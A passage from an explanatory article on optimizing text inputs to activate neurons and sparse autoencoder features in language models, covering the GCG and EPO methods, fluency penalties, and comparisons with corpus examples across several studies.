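where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the two embeddings. For a text of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, one backward pass therefore gives estimates for 600,000 possible swaps. The estimates are rough, because the gradient describes small changes and a swap is a large one. An algorithm called *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG) therefore checks the most promising swaps by running the model:

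1. Start with a text, often random tokens.
2. Calculate the gradient and list the tokens with the best estimates at each position.
3. Create a set of candidate texts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the list.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the highest activation.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the gradient estimates on 50 sparse autoencoder features. Swaps near the top of the list were not much more likely to raise the activation than swaps further down, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the gradient provides some guidance.

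The search can also get stuck. If a neuron responds to a word that consists of two tokens, swapping in either token alone may not help. A feature that fires on a single token is also difficult to optimize for, because the search may never try that token.

### The fluency penalty

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, their objective is

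$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives each token after the ones before it. $H$ is the text's *cross-entropy*, and $e^H$ is its *perplexity*. A perplexity of 82 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 82 equally likely ones.

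The penalty does the job of a learned image prior. For texts of a fixed length, maximizing $L_\lambda$ is the same as maximizing

$$\log p(t) + \frac{n}{\lambda}\, a(t).$$

The target of the search is therefore the mode of the distribution that Zhou and colleagues proposed for images, with $\beta = n/\lambda$. For text, however, a language model can calculate $\log p(t)$ directly.

Thompson and colleagues found the three strings below in a single search on a neuron in layer 2 of the language model Pythia-12B. The last three columns show the objective's value for different penalties.

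| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" | 2.59 | 4.40 | 2.15 | 0.39 | **−6.21** |
| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.08 | **1.56** | −7.91 |
| "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 6.71 | 11.96 | **5.51** | 0.73 | −17.21 |

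A weak penalty selects the improbable string with the highest activation, and a strong one selects the most fluent string. Passages of 12 tokens in the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. By this measure, the first string is fairly ordinary and the last is far outside the normal range, although even the first is hardly good English.

No single value of $\lambda$ suits every unit, so Thompson and colleagues developed *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization* (EPO), which searches with eight values at once and keeps the best text for each value. The user can compare fluent texts with texts that activate the unit more strongly.

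Cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of fluency. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that cross-entropy agreed closely with people's ratings on a subset of texts, but they note that it favors generic sentences and repeated words.

### Neurons and directions in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B in the most detail. They ran EPO 60 times, starting from random 12-token texts. At activations above 5, the neuron responded almost only to phrases that introduce an example.

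| Text found by EPO | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "company-phone-number,email-address Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |

Corpus examples would have been enough to show that the neuron responds to "for example". The optimized texts also included misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if", which people rarely write. The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which would be hard to tell from texts that each contain only one.

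Thompson and colleagues compared the optimized texts with the 64 texts that activated the neuron most among 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimized texts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher, so their advantage for this neuron did not come only from gibberish. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs, so someone who ran the search once could have missed the pattern.

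They also optimized text for 350 random directions in Pythia's activation space. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO found higher activations than a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only optimized texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile examples produced slightly higher activations, so EPO's advantage on these directions depended on text unlike the Pile's.

Neuron 1000 in layer 3 remained hard to interpret. The optimized texts contained words such as "modules" and "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending". They activated the neuron above its corpus maximum of 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues could not find a clear description that covered them all.

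### Sparse autoencoder features

Unlike Thompson and colleagues, Graham and colleagues later tested sparse autoencoder features. Their benchmark contains 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, chosen by hand to vary in how often they fire and how many different words activate them.

They also developed two versions of EPO that can change many tokens at once. EPO-Assist periodically prompts GPT-4o to write new variations of the texts found so far. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activation and uses another language model to rewrite most of the others. The table gives results for 102 Gemma features, counting only texts with a cross-entropy from 3 to 9. Activations are relative to each feature's highest recorded activation in a corpus.

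| Source of text | Average relative activation | Share of features where it beats corpus examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | about 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, given corpus examples and a description | 0.45 | 17% |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | – |

The averages should be treated with some caution because one corpus example scored 35, when none should score above 1. The recorded maximum must therefore be wrong or not comparable for at least one feature. The advantage was also much smaller when Graham and colleagues maximized the average activation over the whole text instead of the highest activation at any token. With this objective, EPO beat the corpus examples for 67% of features, and EPO-Inpainting did so for 50%.

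Optimized text added information about two features. The corpus examples for the first suggested that it mostly responds to recent celebrities, but texts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more. The second had a misleading published description, and optimized texts showed that it mostly fires on the number "1". GPT-4o had relied on the description and failed to activate the feature strongly.

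Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ADAPT, first builds texts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then improves them by swapping tokens. It reached higher activations than GCG for 70% of features and higher activations than EPO for 79%. It can also optimize a text for two features together. For a feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, it produced a text containing "Stark magnet", a combination that a corpus may not contain.

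EPO did worse than GCG in this study but much better in *ContextBench*, perhaps partly because *ContextBench* excluded very improbable texts, which GCG often produces, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. They also gave EPO only 50 rounds, whereas Thompson and colleagues had used 300.

Cardoso and colleagues also questioned whether fluency helps people understand a unit. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered activations. Three raters then scored, from 1 to 5, how clearly the texts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. Ratings were about the same with and without the penalty. Texts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for GCG.

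This differs from unconstrained image optimization, where very high activations often come with unreadable noise. This may be because even a jumble of tokens contains recognizable words, and one of them may be what the feature responds to. But the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples, so the ratings show whether people can recognize a known pattern in the text, not whether they could discover it from the text alone.

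### What researchers use in practice

Researchers mostly rely on corpus examples. Cardoso and colleagues, who propose an alternative, call corpus search the standard approach. In recent work, a language model usually reads the examples and writes a description of the unit. *NeuronScope* gives the model excerpts with the activating tokens marked. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, ranks such excerpts by activation.

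Many researchers also use lower-ranked examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes documents that do not activate the feature. The research group EleutherAI tests descriptions by drawing examples from different levels of activation and asking a language model which texts activate the feature.

Compute is an important reason for this preference. In Thompson and colleagues' setup, one EPO run processes about 920,000 tokens, far fewer than the 500 million in a corpus search. But, as with images, one search covers every unit. An autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 2B can have 16,384 features. Cardoso and colleagues report that a run takes about 80 seconds, so optimizing one text per feature would take about 15 days on one graphics processor. Optimization makes more sense for combinations of units that nobody has searched for. Unlike a corpus search,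 it can also give different results on each run.

Researchers have found other uses for the optimization techniques. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) optimizes a feature's label instead of its input, using a mixture of tokens to find the label that best predicts the feature's activations. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses EPO to control a model's persona. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates descriptions from a feature's decoder direction, but still checks them against top corpus examples. For a feature already labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", it gave "forever", the word that consistently activated the feature most in the corpus examples.

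Researchers can also have a language model write text that is not in the corpus. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a model writes varied, natural sentences that should activate a feature if its description is right. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generates texts similar to a feature's corpus examples. People could not distinguish these texts from real examples, yet many features that seemed interpretable often failed to fire on them. So even when a feature's corpus examples share a clear pattern, the feature may not respond every time that pattern appears.
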